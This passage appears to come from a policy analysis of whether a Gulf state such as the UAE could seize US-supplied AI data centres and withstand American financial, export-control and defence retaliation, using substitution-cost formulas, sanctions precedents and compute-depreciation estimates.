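(1 − ω)^(−1/(σ − 1))

An Emirati company might buy 95% of its foreign financial services from banks that comply with US sanctions and 5% from Chinese banks. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups (σ) is 3, losing the first group makes the services about 4.5 times as expensive. If the company had bought 10% from Chinese banks, the services would be only about 3.2 times as expensive, and the extra cost would be more than a third lower.

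Clayton and colleagues use a lower σ for finance, 1.78, because banks and payment systems are harder to replace than most goods. The lower σ makes the costs much higher and a small alternative even more valuable.

| Share of suppliers that survives | Cost factor, σ = 3 | Cost factor, σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 366 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 47 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 19 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 8 |

The 19-fold increase applies only to imported financial services. The full formula also accounts for how much a country spends on finance and how far its own banks can replace the lost imports. Suppose, using invented shares, that finance makes up 5% of a country's spending and a fifth of that finance is imported. Losing all but 5% of its foreign suppliers would cost the country roughly 3.3% of its income. If it kept 10% of them, the loss would be about 2.5%. The UAE would probably lose more, since it is a financial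 centre.

*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund, concludes that a small or medium-sized economy can resist much of the pressure if a rival provider has a tenth of the market. It adds that a disproportionate part of the loss of American power would come as a Chinese alternative grew from 1% to 10% of the market. On this view, China's small share of world finance should not reassure American officials.

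By coincidence, mBridge's average flow of $2.5 billion is a tenth of the UAE's estimated $25 billion in normal monthly payments. A defender of the Gulf's hedging could say that the UAE already has its 10%. The holding-time formula would understate the value of that share because it weights every dollar of payments equally. The host would spend its scarce yuan on whatever it needed most, such as insulin or parts for a desalination plant, so the first billion dollars of payments would be worth much more than the tenth billion.

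The formula also covers only what a country buys. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) cites the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that a country's dependence on a trade relationship is determined by how well it could find other suppliers and buyers if that relationship were cut. A Gulf host could find other buyers fairly easily, since many refineries can use its oil, but it would find it harder to replace its suppliers of banking, aircraft parts and weapons.

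### When the alternative disappears too

The argument fails if secondary sanctions also remove the alternative. The formula takes the surviving share as given, but a Chinese bank that values its New York accounts could stop serving the host the day the Treasury threatens it. If the UAE starts with 10% of its financial services from China and the threat drives away nine-tenths of that, the surviving share is 1%. The cost factor then rises from 3.2 to 10 with the σ that assumes easier substitution, or from 19 to 366 with the σ that Clayton and colleagues use. If every bank leaves, the host can't buy the service at any price.

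In Clayton and colleagues' model, a foreign company obeys the hegemon when losing access to the hegemon's network would hurt it more than complying, and they describe secondary sanctions as this kind of choice. They calculate American power both for the United States alone and for a coalition that includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and South Korea. The coalition often controls more than 80% or 90% of a country's imported finance. It does not include Chinese banks, but a successful threat of secondary sanctions would in effect add some of them for as long as the dispute lasted.

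Another paper by Clayton and colleagues helps explain why Beijing's goodwill might not prevent this. They find that the best mix of threats against private companies and governments depends on how strong each channel of pressure is. Washington has limited power to make China's government give up a Gulf partner but a great deal of power over an individual bank with dollar accounts, so it would naturally threaten the bank.

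Clayton and colleagues argue that after 2014 Russia built enough of an alternative financial system, partly by connecting to Chinese systems, to blunt the sanctions of 2022. Their argument fits the first two years of the war but not the period after December 2023, when American threats led many Chinese banks to refuse Russian payments even though the systems still worked.

Trade still continued through small banks and payment agents, whose commissions of up to 6% were far below a tenfold increase in cost. The surviving share therefore stayed above zero, and a weaker form of the theory holds. A host should count only the part of its alternative that would survive an American threat, such as banks with no dollar business to lose. Russia had years to find such banks, whereas the UAE would be starting with mBridge's members, the biggest of which have a lot of dollar business at risk.

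Departures from a network can also lead to more departures. Clayton and colleagues note that when Washington persuaded some governments to reject Huawei's 5G equipment, the technology became less attractive to countries Washington could not pressure directly. mBridge could lose its appeal in the same way, because each bank that left would give the rest fewer partners to trade with and might make them more nervous about staying.

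The cost formula describes the medium run, after companies have had a chance to rearrange their purchases, and leaves out the initial shock. Setting up a new banking relationship can take months of checks even in normal times. If the UAE's usable reserves lasted only 30 days, they would run out before costs fell to the manageable levels in the table. An alternative payment channel therefore has to be in use before the crisis, with Emirati importers paying Chinese suppliers through it every week.

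### Retaliation outside finance

Washington could use more than banks to put pressure on the UAE. Clayton and colleagues argue that a threat is stronger when it covers several things the target needs at once, and the UAE uses the dollar and buys chips, software, aircraft and air defence from the United States.

The host would probably lose access to new chips first. The Commerce Department could withdraw the licence exemption it gave the UAE in July 2026 and stop further shipments. If the host seized Stargate UAE when only the first 200 MW was running, it would have the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s but give up the other 1.75 million or so planned for the first phase. A host that wanted a large stock of compute would do better to wait until 2028, but that would give Washington years to notice a change in its intentions.

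The manufacturers would also stop supporting the machines. Servers need replacement parts, and the software that runs AI chips needs regular updates for security and for new kinds of models. Most of the hardware and software would remain usable for some time without support, but faults would accumulate and the host's engineers would have to fix them alone.

Cloud services could fail much faster. Abu Dhabi's government agreed in 2025 to run its digital services on a cloud system from Microsoft and G42's subsidiary Core42. A blocking order or a new export restriction could force Microsoft to stop serving its Emirati customers, including hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the takeover. India saw a milder case in July 2025, when Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, a refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU sanctioned it. Microsoft restored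 the services after Nayara went to court in Delhi. An Emirati court could order Microsoft to restore service, but the company would be very unlikely to defy Washington by complying.

Air defence would be the most dangerous loss. The UAE's main defences against Iran's ballistic missiles, Patriot and THAAD, use American interceptors. The UAE also has a South Korean system, Cheongung-II, which gives it some protection from an American cut-off if Seoul is willing to keep supplying it. Chinese systems would take a long time to deliver, and Emirati crews would need training on them.

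The United States has punished partners in this way before. In 2019 it removed Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air defence system, though Turkey was not under missile attack at the time. Washington might hesitate to leave the UAE undefended while American troops were still at Al Dhafra, or while an Iranian victory would hurt its other partners. It would be much freer to do so after withdrawing its forces.

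A host's endurance also depends on how long its air-defence interceptors would last, which is the number in stock divided by net monthly use (the number fired minus the number other countries supply). The UAE doesn't publish its stocks. In a renewed war with Iran, its interceptors could run out before its money did, and it couldn't buy Patriot missiles with yuan. A host can hold out only until the first essential supply runs out, so a better payment channel wouldn't help it last longer if that supply was interceptors.

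### How long the compute would stay useful

Seized AI chips would lose their value slowly if the host could get them working at all. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of the chips in a year. A host could cope with losses at that rate by using parts from broken servers to repair others. Failures in power supplies, cooling and network equipment would cause further losses, but China could supply replacements for much of that equipment.

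The seized chips would be outdated before most of them broke. An H100 does about three times the work of an A100, released two years earlier. If progress continued at that pace, after two years the host's chips would do a third as much work as the same number of new ones, and companies elsewhere would also be buying far more new chips. The host could still run useful models, but its compute would be less useful each month for competing with American or Chinese laboratories.

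A takeover might yield two or three years of useful computing, but the host's money could run out within one to three months of a severe freeze. A government that wants to become a lasting AI power would therefore have to settle with Washington, or find a sponsor for its whole economy, long before it had used most of the computing capacity it seized.

#### A host that needs only weeks

A government might want the machines for a single task, such as training a model. At 40% of its theoretical speed, the first 200 MW could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 calculations in a month, nearly seven times what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The host could also run existing open models at very large scale for intelligence analysis or military planning during a war.

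Thirty days of reserves would be enough for that. Washington might also begin with G42 and take several weeks to move on to banks and reserves, which would give the host more time. Retaliation could punish such a government afterwards but could not prevent it from using the compute.

The delay at the start matters more in this case. After a physical seizure, the host might need weeks to get reliable work out of the machines while already using up its reserves. An order to G42 would avoid most of that delay. Secret use would avoid it altogether, since the United States would not retaliate until it found out. The host would then not need a non-dollar payment channel while the work was going on.

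Sanctions would last much longer than the task. The United States froze Iranian assets in 1979 and held them for 14 months, and Russia's central bank has lacked access to nearly half its reserves for more than four years. A host that used the compute for three weeks might have to withstand sanctions for years, and an extra three days of payments from mBridge would not help. The host could offer to return the data centre in exchange for its money, which might shorten the dispute if the machines were intact. But Washington would still have reason to hold out for a penalty large enough to deter other hosts from doing the same.

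The gain would also have to be something money can't buy. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, roughly the 2025 rental price, a month of compute from the 200 MW is worth about $360 million. The UAE normally makes more than that in foreign payments every half-day. The $229 billion that a 90% freeze would lock up could pay for about 50 years of the same compute.

A short takeover therefore makes no commercial sense. It could make sense to a government that urgently needed computing for a purpose the United States would not allow, and that thought it had lost American protection or was about to. Such a government would fear sanctions much less, because it would expect to lose its chips, weapons and dollars anyway.
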